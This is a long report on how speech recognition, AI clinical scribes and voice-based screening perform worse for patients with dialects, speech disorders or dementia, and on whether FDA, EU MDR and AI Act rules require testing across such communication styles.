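Zolnoori and colleagues compared four speech recognisers on recordings of real conversations between nurses and home-care patients. With Amazon's general-purpose service, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that all four recognisers did worse for Black patients, and that the differences were largest in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping. The study compared patients by race, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Two of the recognisers, Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper, date from 2020 and 2022, so current error rates may well be lower.

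### Slurred speech, aphasia and dementia

Illness can affect speech recognition even more than accent does. Dysarthria is slurred or imprecise speech from poor control of the speech muscles. A stroke can cause it suddenly, so some callers to an emergency line are likely to have it. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services in September 2025. The leading services had a word error rate (WER) of 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria and about 18% for moderate dysarthria, but every service had a WER above 51% for severe dysarthria.

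Four of the eight systems were general AI models that take in audio directly, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did no better on severe dysarthria than the conventional recognisers, although they might have been expected to use context to fill in unclear words. One recogniser's medical-vocabulary version did slightly worse on moderate dysarthria than its standard version (23.8% against 21.8%). The recordings came from only eight people, two of them with mild dysarthria, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between mild and severe is very large.

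Dementia has a smaller but fairly consistent effect. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 83 older adults reading the same voice-assistant commands, so differences in wording could not explain the result. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the word error rate was about 14 points higher for speakers with dementia than for healthy speakers. There was no detectable difference between speakers with mild impairment and healthy speakers. Loudness, voice quality and pauses all predicted errors. The study tested two small versions of Whisper, and the gap was narrower with the larger one.

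*The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a collection of German recordings, also found a gap with Whisper large-v3, and in this study mild impairment raised the error rate as well. The table gives examples from these studies, but the rates can't be compared across rows because the tasks, languages and recording conditions differ.

| Source | Recogniser | Group with fewer errors | Group with more errors |
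|---|---|---|---|
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Amazon's general service | White home-care patients: 33% | Black home-care patients: 50% |
| *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* | Whisper large-v3 | Healthy, describing a picture: 7.6% | Dementia, describing a picture: 18.5% |
| Alsayegh and Masood | AssemblyAI, the best on severe dysarthria | Mild dysarthria: 1.7% | Severe dysarthria: 51.8% |

A faulty transcript can still be good enough for some purposes. In one of the German tasks, people named as many animals as they could in a minute. Whisper's WER was about 18%, but scores computed from its transcripts had a 0.99 correlation with scores from human transcripts. Counting animals requires only a list of nouns, so it leaves much more room for error than triage, where a system has to distinguish "has gone" from "has not gone".

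There is less evidence on aphasia. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research that found word error rates of 20% to 60% for people with aphasia, with an average of 38%. Recognisers can also make these patients seem more fluent than they are. According to *Artificial intelligence-based speech error detection to differentiate primary progressive aphasia variants*, standard recognisers often "correct away" the repetitions, substitutions and pauses that a neurologist would use to diagnose them.

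### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. The scribe's mistakes can enter the record that other clinicians and software rely on, whether or not the law classes it as a medical device.

The most direct test of dialect comes from the Netherlands. In *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*, Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues (2026) played recordings of ten acted consultations to three commercial AI scribes, and clinicians scored the notes out of 5. Notes from consultations in Gronings, a regional dialect, averaged 3.77, against 3.98 for the same medical content in standard Dutch. The median was 4.2 for both, so the lower average for dialect came mostly from some low-scoring sections. Notes from consultations with patients who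 kept wandering off the subject scored highest, at 4.18.

Only two of the ten scripts were in dialect, and the pattern varied between products and specialties, so this is weak evidence that dialect was the cause. Hoekman and colleagues tested the products in December 2024, almost two years before publishing the results.

Scribes can also invent things nobody said. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote, mostly in August 2026. This is the most current evidence on scribes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes contained an invented patient identity. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where no examination was possible. Without invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record would often prevent, the rate was 24.8%.

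That rate depends heavily on how strict the checker is. Under different review standards, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes had a failure. The study also compares products rather than groups of patients. One product, which wrote half of the notes, worked from written transcripts, so the speaker's accent could not have affected those notes. It is unclear whether scribes invent more when they cannot follow the speaker. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Koenecke and colleagues argue that scribe errors fall disproportionately on people with speech or language disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents.

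Patients who use an interpreter face an extra source of error. In simulated consultations in English and Spanish, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes. A doctor who speaks only English would do the same, but a scribe that can process both languages receives the patient's original words as well as the translation, so it could in principle flag a mismatch. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) summarises user feedback, which includes complaints of misinterpretation and incomplete translation in visits with interpreters.

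### What studies in real clinics measured

Studies in working clinics have mostly tested whether AI scribes help doctors. A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with usual practice, with more than 48,000 visits in the scribe groups. Measures of burnout improved somewhat, but the scribes still made clinically significant errors, according to Cheng (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*. The trial relied on physicians to report errors in a survey and did not audit the notes, so it would have missed any error that the physician missed.

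Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, reports on 169 consultations at a hospital in Singapore, where doctors using the scribe spent 15% less time on documentation and made eye contact for a larger share of the consultation. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency department encounters which found that an AI scribe and human scribes wrote notes of comparable quality for adults. It also describes a hospital where doctors used the scribe in only 11.2% of 8,740 encounters. If doctors leave a scribe off for patients who are hard to understand, figures from routine use will overstate how well it works.

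These studies measured time, workload and note quality, so they cannot show whether patients with an accent, a speech disorder or dementia received worse care as a result. *Beyond Time Saved* observes that research on scribes tends to mention unequal performance as a caveat without measuring it.

### Screening for depression and dementia by voice

Some software looks for signs of illness in the voice itself. People with depression tend to speak more slowly, vary their pitch less and say less, according to *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*. But someone speaking a second language may also talk slowly and say little, and dialects differ in intonation. Cohn and colleagues found slower speech and lower pitch in people with dementia. Software that treats these features as signs of depression could therefore mistake an accent or another illness for depression.

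Some of the signals are also weak. A meta-analysis in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* found that average pitch was 1.82 Hz lower in people with depression, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two people's voices usually differ in pitch by much more than that. The signs may also differ between men and women. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* reports that a study of 61 older Koreans with depression found such differences.

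A different risk is that software that screens transcripts for dementia might make a healthy person with an unfamiliar accent look impaired. Cohn and colleagues describe earlier research in which software detected dementia better from transcripts that contained the speech recogniser's errors than from perfect ones, apparently because recognisers make more errors when a speaker has dementia. Recognisers also make more errors when a speaker has an unfamiliar accent.

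There seem to be no direct tests of this. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of the ethical and legal issues, reports that typical adult speakers are over-represented in voice datasets and that racial and gender disparities remain unexplored. In *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression*, Le, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) looked for vocal signs of depression shared by 123 Vietnamese and 128 Japanese speakers. But the Vietnamese participants rated their own symptoms while clinicians rated the Japanese participants, so it is hard to separate the effect of language from that of the rating method.

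The measured accuracy of a depression model can depend heavily on the questionnaire used to judge it. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* applied one model to recordings of pregnant participants and compared its scores with two questionnaires, using the same people and recordings for both. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person with depression above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.645 against a questionnaire that concentrates on psychological symptoms and 0.510 against one that also asks about physical symptoms, which pregnancy itself can cause. Even the higher AUC is low for a screening test, and agreement with a questionnaire does not establish that patients benefit from screening.

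## Does the FDA require testing across communication styles?

No general FDA rule specifically requires makers to test across dialect, health literacy, emotional register or cognitive state. The law does require devices to be safe and effective for their intended patients, and draft guidance from January 2025 recommends measuring performance in subgroups. Whether either covers differences in how patients communicate, such as calling diabetes "sugar", depends on how a reviewer interprets the general wording and whether the FDA reviews the product at all.

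### Which products the FDA reviews

The exemption for decision-support software, which Congress created in 2016, has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must also display or analyse medical information, advise a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for its advice. Another law firm, Covington, says in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the last condition is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software to make a decision about a patient.

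This is why the exemption leaves out software that advises patients directly. A patient usually can't evaluate a conclusion like "possible heart attack, because of chest pressure and sweating" the way a nurse can.

The FDA relaxed its policy for clinicians' software in January 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), the agency now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a professional a single recommendation, as long as the recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

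The exemption assumes that the professional can catch the software's mistakes, but they are less likely to catch a mistake about what the patient said. Suppose a tool summarises the woman's message for a nurse and turns "I got sugar, too" into "reports eating sugar". The nurse can check whether the advice follows from the summary, but will not discover that the woman said she has diabetes unless the tool also shows the original message.

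Other products fall outside FDA review for different reasons:

| Product | Does the FDA review it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Triage chatbot that advises patients | Generally yes | It has a medical purpose, and the exemption covers only advice to professionals |
| Decision support for clinicians | Not if it meets the four conditions | Congress excluded it |
| Wellness app | Not if its purpose is unrelated to disease | Congress excluded it |
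| Scribe that only drafts notes | Probably not | The FDA has described documentation as an administrative function |
| General-purpose chatbot | Generally not | Its developer does not intend it as a medical device |

The last two rows draw on FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers. It also notes that a company may adapt a general-purpose model into an application that does count as a device, so the same model can be subject to review in one product and not in another. A single product can also contain both device and non-device software, because the FDA looks at each function separately. A scribe that started suggesting diagnoses would need to qualify for the decision-support exemption or go through review.

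Even the first row has exceptions. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk software that meets the definition of a device. This policy has long covered simple tools that match a checklist of symptoms to possible conditions and suggest when to see a doctor. A chatbot that interprets free text and assesses whether chest pressure is an emergency does much more, but the boundary between the two isn't sharp. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a new draft of the policy among the agency's top priorities.

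The agency also relaxed its wellness policy in January 2026. It will no longer focus on certain products that measure things such as blood glucose, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). That change matters little for language, but the older exclusion matters more because an app sold for everyday stress can avoid review even if some of its users describe symptoms of serious illness to it.

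### Safe and effective for whom?

The maker of a new type of device must provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, and effective if it will produce clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population".

Neither the definition of effectiveness nor the definition of safety requires a device to work equally well for every group. A device is effective if it works for a significant portion of patients. The triage tool in the earlier example caught 97% of heart attacks in patients who spoke standard English and 77% in those who spoke dialect, but its maker could argue that catching 95% overall easily meets that definition. The safety assessment counts the 23 missed heart attacks among dialect speakers as risks, but it also counts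 the benefits to everyone else.

If nobody tested dialect speakers, the FDA would not have the 77% figure to weigh. It could ask the maker for more evidence, or authorise the device for a narrower population. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, mentions the second option, saying that poor performance in a subgroup may affect who the device is for. Narrowing the population works reasonably well when a clinician chooses the device and can check the patient's age, but badly when patients open the tool themselves. The woman with chest pressure is unlikely to read a label restricting the tool to speakers of standard English, and she may not think it excludes her. The draft also warns that telling users about a significant risk to some of them may not be enough to control it.

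A separate regulation came closer to explicitly requiring testing. Makers had to validate a device's design to ensure that the device met "defined user needs and intended uses", including by testing it under actual or simulated conditions of use. In February 2026 the FDA replaced most of that regulation with ISO 13485, an international quality standard whose requirements it considers substantially similar.

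This duty could easily cover communication style. If the intended users include people with dementia, simulated use should arguably include them too. But the maker defines the user needs, and the FDA generally doesn't check compliance with its quality rules when it reviews a 510(k). A maker could therefore define those needs too narrowly without a reviewer noticing before the product goes on sale.

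Congress has also required manufacturers to submit "diversity action plans" for studies of certain devices. These plans concern who takes part in a study, so they could increase the variety of speakers, but they would not by themselves require manufacturers to report results by dialect.

### How equivalence carries a gap forward

In a 510(k), the maker compares its product with the predicate on intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

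Suppose the maker of the first triage tool tested it almost entirely on standard English and measured a sensitivity of 97%, meaning it caught 97% of heart attacks. A second maker tests a new tool on similar patients, also gets 97%, and shows that the two are equivalent. The second tool may be worse or better for dialect speakers, but the comparison doesn't show which. A third maker can then use the second tool as its predicate.

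Testing the first tool on dialect speakers would not necessarily solve the problem, because equivalence holds a new tool only to the standard of the older one. If the first tool caught 77% of dialect speakers' heart attacks and the FDA authorised it anyway, a new tool that also caught 77% would be no worse than its predicate. Even a gap that testing had revealed could therefore persist.

The FDA draft includes a sample 510(k) summary that shows how this could happen. It describes an invented AI tool that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". A table compares the new tool with its predicate on overall sensitivity, specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) and the share of positive results that are correct. The sample also breaks down the new tool's results by race, age, hospital and recording equipment, but it doesn't do this for the predicate. A reader could see that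 the new tool does worse for one group than for others, but not whether it does worse for that group than the predicate does.

An AI device can claim equivalence to a non-AI predicate only if it doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A chatbot has to interpret phrases like "bearing down on my chest", which a tick-box questionnaire doesn't. The FDA could reasonably treat comprehension of free text as a different question, which would rule out the questionnaire as a predicate and probably send the first such chatbot through De Novo review. The agency could then require dialect testing of every later product of that type.

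### What the 2025 draft guidance recommends

The draft is the FDA's most detailed account of how makers should test AI devices, but it is not yet final. For fiscal 2026, the agency put finalising it on the "B-list", for documents it will publish if resources permit. According to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), on October 1 the FDA made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. The draft became more important in January 2026, when, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software.

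The draft warns that AI models are particularly prone to unexpected differences in performance between groups, because they can learn misleading patterns from their training data. It recommends that the maker's analysis plan generally cover these subgroups:

- Patients' sex, age, race and ethnicity
- Disease variables, such as severity
- The clinical site and the equipment that collected the data
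- Where applicable, the conditions of use (including the user's skill), the device's settings and "other relevant confounding factors"

A related passage on whether the data represent the intended patients adds height, weight and comorbidities (other illnesses). Neither passage mentions dialect, literacy, emotional state or cognition by name, although some of the listed characteristics overlap with them.

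| Trait | Where the draft mentions it | Nearest recommendation on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Nowhere | Results by race, ethnicity and clinical site |
| Health literacy | Only in advice on the reading level of labels and other information | Results by the user's skill level |
| Emotional register | Nowhere | A description of what patients were doing when the data were recorded |
| Cognitive state | Only in advice on presenting information to users | Data on comorbidities, which could include dementia |

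The text under the draft's "communication style" heading is about how a device should present information to its users. It does not discuss how patients express themselves.

Clinical site is probably the most useful of these substitutes for dialect. The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If one were in Alabama and another in Minnesota, a tool that made more errors with Southern speech might do noticeably worse in Alabama. But differences in disease or local medical practice could also cause that result, and the maker could not tell which was responsible without recording how patients spoke. Race is a weaker substitute, because many Black patients don't speak African American English and many white patients speak a regional dialect.

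The draft is more likely to cover cognitive state than dialect, literacy or emotional state. A maker that followed it closely would describe how common dementia was among its test patients and might report results for patients with dementia separately. A list of comorbidities is less likely to include intoxication or delirium, particularly if they began on the day of the call.

A device's intended use could also bring emotional register into testing. A chatbot that treats depression has to work for people with depression, many of whom speak flatly or say little. Severity of depression is a disease variable, so it would be a natural subgroup to test. A chest-pain tool's intended use has no such link to emotion, even though patients' fear or minimising of symptoms could affect its advice.

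The reference to other confounding factors is the broadest of the draft's recommendations on subgroups. Given the studies described earlier, a reviewer would have good grounds to include dialect, literacy and tone among those factors, at least for software that depends on patients' words. The draft also recommends assessing, to a degree that depends on the risk, how robust a model is to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". Differences in patients' wording are among the most foreseeable of these changes.

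However, other passages would let a careful maker follow the draft and still learn little about these groups. If a relevant patient characteristic is missing from the data, the maker may explain why and justify going without it. Records rarely contain health literacy or dialect, so makers could nearly always give that explanation. The maker also needs enough patients for a statistically reliable subgroup result only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it should include "reasonable numbers". A maker that says nothing about dialect therefore has less testing to do than one that claims its product handles dialect well.

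The sample summary shows how few patients that could mean. Its invented study has 25,000 patients, of whom 0.3%, or 75 people, are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. If Disease X is as common among them as in the whole study (20%), about 15 of them have it. If the tool detected 13 of those 15, its true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be from about 62% to 96%. Under the draft, makers should report this uncertainty.

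The third passage is the usual statement that guidance is not binding. In April 2026, the FDA's device director, Michelle Tarver, said that makers are required to train AI on data that reflect the intended population and should validate it in that population (MedTech Dive, 2026). But the draft only recommends, "as a starting point", that validation data sufficiently represent that population.

### Appendix C and the patients a test leaves out

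Appendix C of the draft, on performance validation, covers how to plan and analyse a study. It does not list patient groups, but several of its recommendations would work well for testing across communication styles.

The FDA warns, for example, about software that rejects poor-quality inputs before analysing them, such as a phone app for detecting skin disease that discards blurry photographs. If those photographs tend to show the hardest cases, the app will seem more accurate than it is. Software that processes patients' speech can have the same problem if it rejects speech it cannot transcribe. The rejected callers are likely to include disproportionately many people with slurred speech, dementia or an unfamiliar accent.

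The appendix recommends reporting how many cases the software rejected and recalculating accuracy as if it had got all of them wrong. Suppose a voice triage tool takes 1,000 test calls, rejects 100 as unclear and gets 855 of the remaining 900 right. Its accuracy is 95% on the calls it accepted, but 85.5% if the rejected calls count as errors. A maker can do this calculation without knowing anyone's dialect or diagnosis. The maker would probably also learn a lot about who the rejected callers were by listening to those 100 calls.

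The appendix also discusses precision, which is how much a device's output varies when someone repeats a measurement. According to the appendix, image software can be sensitive to small changes, such as rotating a picture or altering the light. Giving a chatbot the same case in two wordings is a similar test for text, although the draft does not make that comparison. Under the draft, some devices don't need a precision study, for instance because repeated use would expose patients to radiation. That reason would not apply to a chatbot, since its maker can rerun stored messages without involving a patient.

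Another recommendation is to compare a diagnostic device with an alternative, such as clinicians or an older device, on the same patients or data. For a triage tool, clinicians could read the same messages as the software. If both struggled with a confused patient's account, the problem would probably be missing information. If only the software struggled, the wording would be a more likely cause.

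### Advisory meetings and real-world performance

The FDA has twice consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI. The first meeting, in November 2024, was about regulating medical devices that use generative AI, from design through to use. In its briefing paper, the agency noted that a chatbot can accept free text and may receive combinations of information that its developers never encountered. It also noted that a device may rely on an outside model that changes often. An update to that model could therefore make a manufacturer's tests across dialects out of date.

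The second meeting, in November 2025, covered digital mental health devices, the products for which emotional register matters most. They include chatbots that work with or without a clinician's supervision. At the time, the FDA listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as "under construction", with no publication date. The committee only advises the agency, so neither meeting could create a requirement for makers. After the two meetings, the FDA published its discussion paper on generative devices in August 2026.

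Problems that testing misses may appear once patients use a device. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. If a triage tool told the woman with chest pressure to go to bed and she died, its maker might have to report the death. But one report would not show that the tool often misunderstands Southern speech. Someone would have to record how patients spoke and compare results across speech styles.

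The draft guidance encourages makers to monitor performance after sale and to watch for changes in patients' demographics and in the data the device receives. But the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the rules for that type of device call for one. In September 2025 it asked for public comments, due in December, on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this kind of monitoring.

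### How the FDA's texts grade

The grades are the same for all four traits, because no text requires or recommends a test for any of them by name.

| Text | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Covers it only by a general duty | The device must work for a significant portion of its target population |
| Substantial equivalence | Covers it only by a general duty | The comparison reaches these patients only if the evidence includes them |
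| Design validation | Covers it only by a general duty | The device must meet the user needs that the maker defines |
| January 2025 draft guidance | Recommends it without binding force | Subgroups include other relevant factors that may affect performance |
| Committee meetings, 2024 and 2025 | No grade | The committee advises the FDA and sets no rules for makers |
| September 2025 request for comment | No grade | It asks questions and recommends nothing |

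The grade for the draft guidance is generous, because the document isn't final and covers these traits only through general wording. It never mentions dialect or emotional register, so a stricter reader could say it doesn't address them at all.

Under a general duty, the FDA can still ask a maker for specific evidence. The draft says reviewers may request more information about any device, and it encourages makers to discuss their testing plans with the agency in advance. A reviewer who had read the research on patients' wording could ask the maker of a triage chatbot for results by dialect or literacy, but another reviewer applying the same law and draft might not think to ask.

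## Do the EU Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act require it?

Neither EU law explicitly requires makers to test across patients' dialect, health literacy, emotional register or cognitive state. But both impose general duties that go further than the American ones, and a notified body could use several of them to demand such test results. The AI Act's duties are more specific, but they do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and EU lawmakers are considering a change that would exempt devices from most of them.

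### Which software gets an independent review

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), puts devices into four classes by risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

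Makers normally declare the conformity of class I software themselves, so the class assigned under Rule 11 determines whether anyone outside the company can ask about dialect. A triage chatbot is in class IIa at least. Read literally, the rule puts it in class III, because a missed heart attack can kill, but a maker could dispute how directly the software's advice must lead to the death. The notified body examines the technical file of every class III device, but only a sample of a maker's files for class IIa and most class IIb devices.

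### What the MDR requires of the software

Requirement 22 in Annex I of the MDR, on devices for lay persons, is the safety and performance requirement most relevant to communication style. These devices must perform appropriately given "the skills and the means available to lay persons" and the variation a maker can reasonably anticipate in how lay persons use them. The MDR defines a lay person as someone without formal education in healthcare, so the requirement already covers users who lack medical vocabulary.

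A patient operates a symptom checker by describing symptoms, so differences in wording are arguably differences in technique, although lawmakers probably had in mind how people put on a blood-pressure cuff or prick a finger. A notified body could therefore demand evidence that the software still works for people who write in dialect, play down their pain or lose track of the question. It could also ask how the software avoids giving replies that patients misunderstand, because requirement 22 covers errors in interpreting results. Where appropriate, the device must also warn the user when it has failed to produce a valid result, which for a chatbot could mean telling the patient that it could not interpret the message.

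Requirement 22 applies only when a lay person uses the device. If a nurse pastes the patient's message into a triage tool, the nurse is the user, and requirement 17 becomes more important. It covers all device software and requires "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use", along with validation that reflects the state of the art. A tool that gives different answers when the same heart attack is worded in two ways is hard to call reliable, so a notified body could reasonably ask for a paired rewording test. A manufacturer could reply that repeatability means getting the same output from the same input, and that two wordings are two inputs. That reply gets weaker as researchers publish more paired tests and such testing becomes part of the state of the art.

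Under Requirement 17, makers of mobile software must also account for varying light and noise. The MDR therefore has a specific rule for a voice app that fails in a noisy kitchen, but only general wording for one that fails on a Bavarian accent.

Requirement 5 comes closest to naming literacy and cognition. When reducing the risk of use error, the manufacturer must consider users' "technical knowledge, experience, education, training and use environment, where applicable", as well as their medical and physical conditions. Education overlaps with health literacy, and medical conditions include dementia, aphasia and depression, but not the ordinary fear of someone with chest pain. The list does not cover dialect.

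The requirement has two weaknesses. First, it concerns use error, so it fits a patient who misunderstands a question or presses the wrong button better than a woman who says "sugar" when she means diabetes, which is not a use error. Second, it requires only consideration, so a maker could try to satisfy it with a written argument, though a notified body could then ask for the risk analysis and for tests with representative users.

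Under Requirement 23, the label and instructions must suit the education of the intended users and use terms they readily understand. The instructions must also state the device's performance, its target patients and the remaining risks. A notified body could use this requirement to make a company simplify its instructions or add a warning, but not to make it test the algorithm.

### Clinical evaluation and the patients it leaves out

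The maker must also support its claims with clinical evidence that is sufficient for the intended use. Its evaluation plan must include "a clear specification of intended target groups". If the target group is all adults with new symptoms, a notified body could ask why a study enrolled only fluent speakers of the standard language. If the maker runs a clinical investigation (a study of the device on people), it must discuss in the study plan how well the participants represent the target population.

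A maker can sometimes rely on clinical data from an equivalent device instead. The two devices must serve a similar population, "including as regards age, anatomy and physiology", and have the same kind of user. The list does not mention language, so gaps in testing can persist, as they can under the 510(k) route.

The MDR also makes it harder to test across cognitive states. Makers may enrol people who cannot give informed consent only if the study relates directly to a medical condition the person has, comparable data cannot be obtained from people who can consent, and there are scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit. A study of chest-pain triage in people with advanced dementia might not meet those conditions. The conditions protect patients, but they also give makers a defensible reason to leave this group out. They do not apply in the same way to people with mild dementia who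 can still consent, or to simulated patients.

Under all these provisions, the notified body may require further tests or evidence before it issues a certificate. It has no specific duty to do so for dialect or literacy, so two notified bodies could treat the same file differently.

### What the AI Act adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to AI in general and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that is or contains AI generally counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. Most software in class IIa or above will therefore be high-risk, while most class I software will not.

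Article 10, on data, is the provision most likely to cover communication style. It applies to the data a maker uses to train, tune and test a model. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, these data must be "sufficiently representative" and have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which it is used.

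The geographical setting covers regional dialect fairly clearly. The behavioural setting could cover fear or playing down symptoms, since both are normal behaviour in an emergency, though a maker could argue that the phrase describes where people use a system, not how they feel. Literacy and cognitive state fit best under the groups of people concerned.

Article 10 also requires makers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, to take measures against them, and to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The law treats harm to health as a separate ground from unlawful discrimination, so a bias that is likely to harm dialect speakers is covered whether or not EU law protects them from discrimination. A notified body could point to the studies of patients' wording and ask the maker to show how it examined its data for this bias.

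Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system trained and tested on data from its intended setting is presumed to comply with the requirement that data account for that setting. A maker that tests on messages from the regions where it sells would therefore find it easier to show compliance.

Many symptom checkers will run on another company's language model, and their makers cannot inspect its training data. The act requires a written agreement under which the supplier provides the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The maker may still not learn how much Austrian German was in the training data, but it controls its own test data.

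Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires the maker to identify foreseeable risks to health and to test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The maker must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". People with dementia or an intellectual disability are clearly vulnerable, people with low literacy probably are, and a frightened person may be. Speaking a dialect probably does not make someone vulnerable in itself, so dialect would be covered only by the general duty to identify foreseeable risks.

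Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". A confused patient who says that the pain began this morning, and then that it began during the news, produces such an inconsistency, and a notified body could ask how the software responds. However, the article does not require equal accuracy across groups or set a minimum accuracy.

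The AI Act regulates software that recognises people's emotions, but it has no equivalent rule for software that might make errors because of a patient's emotions.

### How much "where applicable" and "when appropriate" weaken the act

"Where applicable" in Article 10 gives the maker of a patient-facing tool little room to avoid the requirement, because such a tool is always meant to be used on some group of people. "Sufficiently representative" leaves more room, because the article does not list the characteristics that matter. A maker could match its data to the population by age and sex and say that this is sufficient.

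The most serious qualifier is in Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires the instructions to state the system's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". The maker is the first to judge what is appropriate, and could decide that figures by dialect would only confuse readers. But a neighbouring clause, which has no such qualifier, requires the instructions to give any "known or foreseeable" circumstance of use that may lead to risks to health. A maker that never tested dialect could not defend an omission just by saying it knew of no problem, because the published research arguably makes the problem foreseeable.

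Article 13 is also limited to instructions for "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that offers the chatbot is a deployer, but a woman using it at home is not, so she has to rely on the MDR's requirement 23.

Annex IV, which sets out what the technical file must contain, is stricter than Article 13. The file must describe the system's limitations, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", along with the characteristics of the test data and any potentially discriminatory impacts. Everything in the annex is required only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", but the maker cannot omit group accuracy just because it considers publication inappropriate. The notified body would therefore see figures that patients might not, but only for the groups the maker chose.

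The table compares how directly the general wording of each provision covers each trait.

| Provision | Dialect | Health literacy | Emotional register | Cognitive state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDR requirement 5 (use error) | No | Fairly clearly | Only as part of an illness | Fairly clearly |
| MDR requirement 17 (software) | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |
| MDR requirement 22 (lay users) | Arguably | Fairly clearly | Arguably | Arguably |
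| MDR requirement 23 (information) | Arguably | Fairly clearly | No | Arguably |
| MDR clinical evaluation | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |
| AI Act Article 9 (risk) | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Fairly clearly |
| AI Act Article 10 (data) | Fairly clearly | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |
| AI Act Article 13 and Annex IV (reporting) | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |
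| AI Act Article 15 (robustness) | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |

On the four-grade scale, "no" means that the provision does not address the matter. Every other cell gets "covers it only by a general duty", however clear the wording.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare results for patients with and without dementia, a maker must know which patients have it. EU data protection law restricts the use of health data and data that reveal ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed makers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems. The permission already applies, so device makers can use it well before their other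 duties begin.

The permission matters most for cognitive state, because a dementia diagnosis is health data. A Turkish accent might reveal ethnic origin, though a Bavarian accent usually does not. A literacy score alone would often fall outside the restricted categories.

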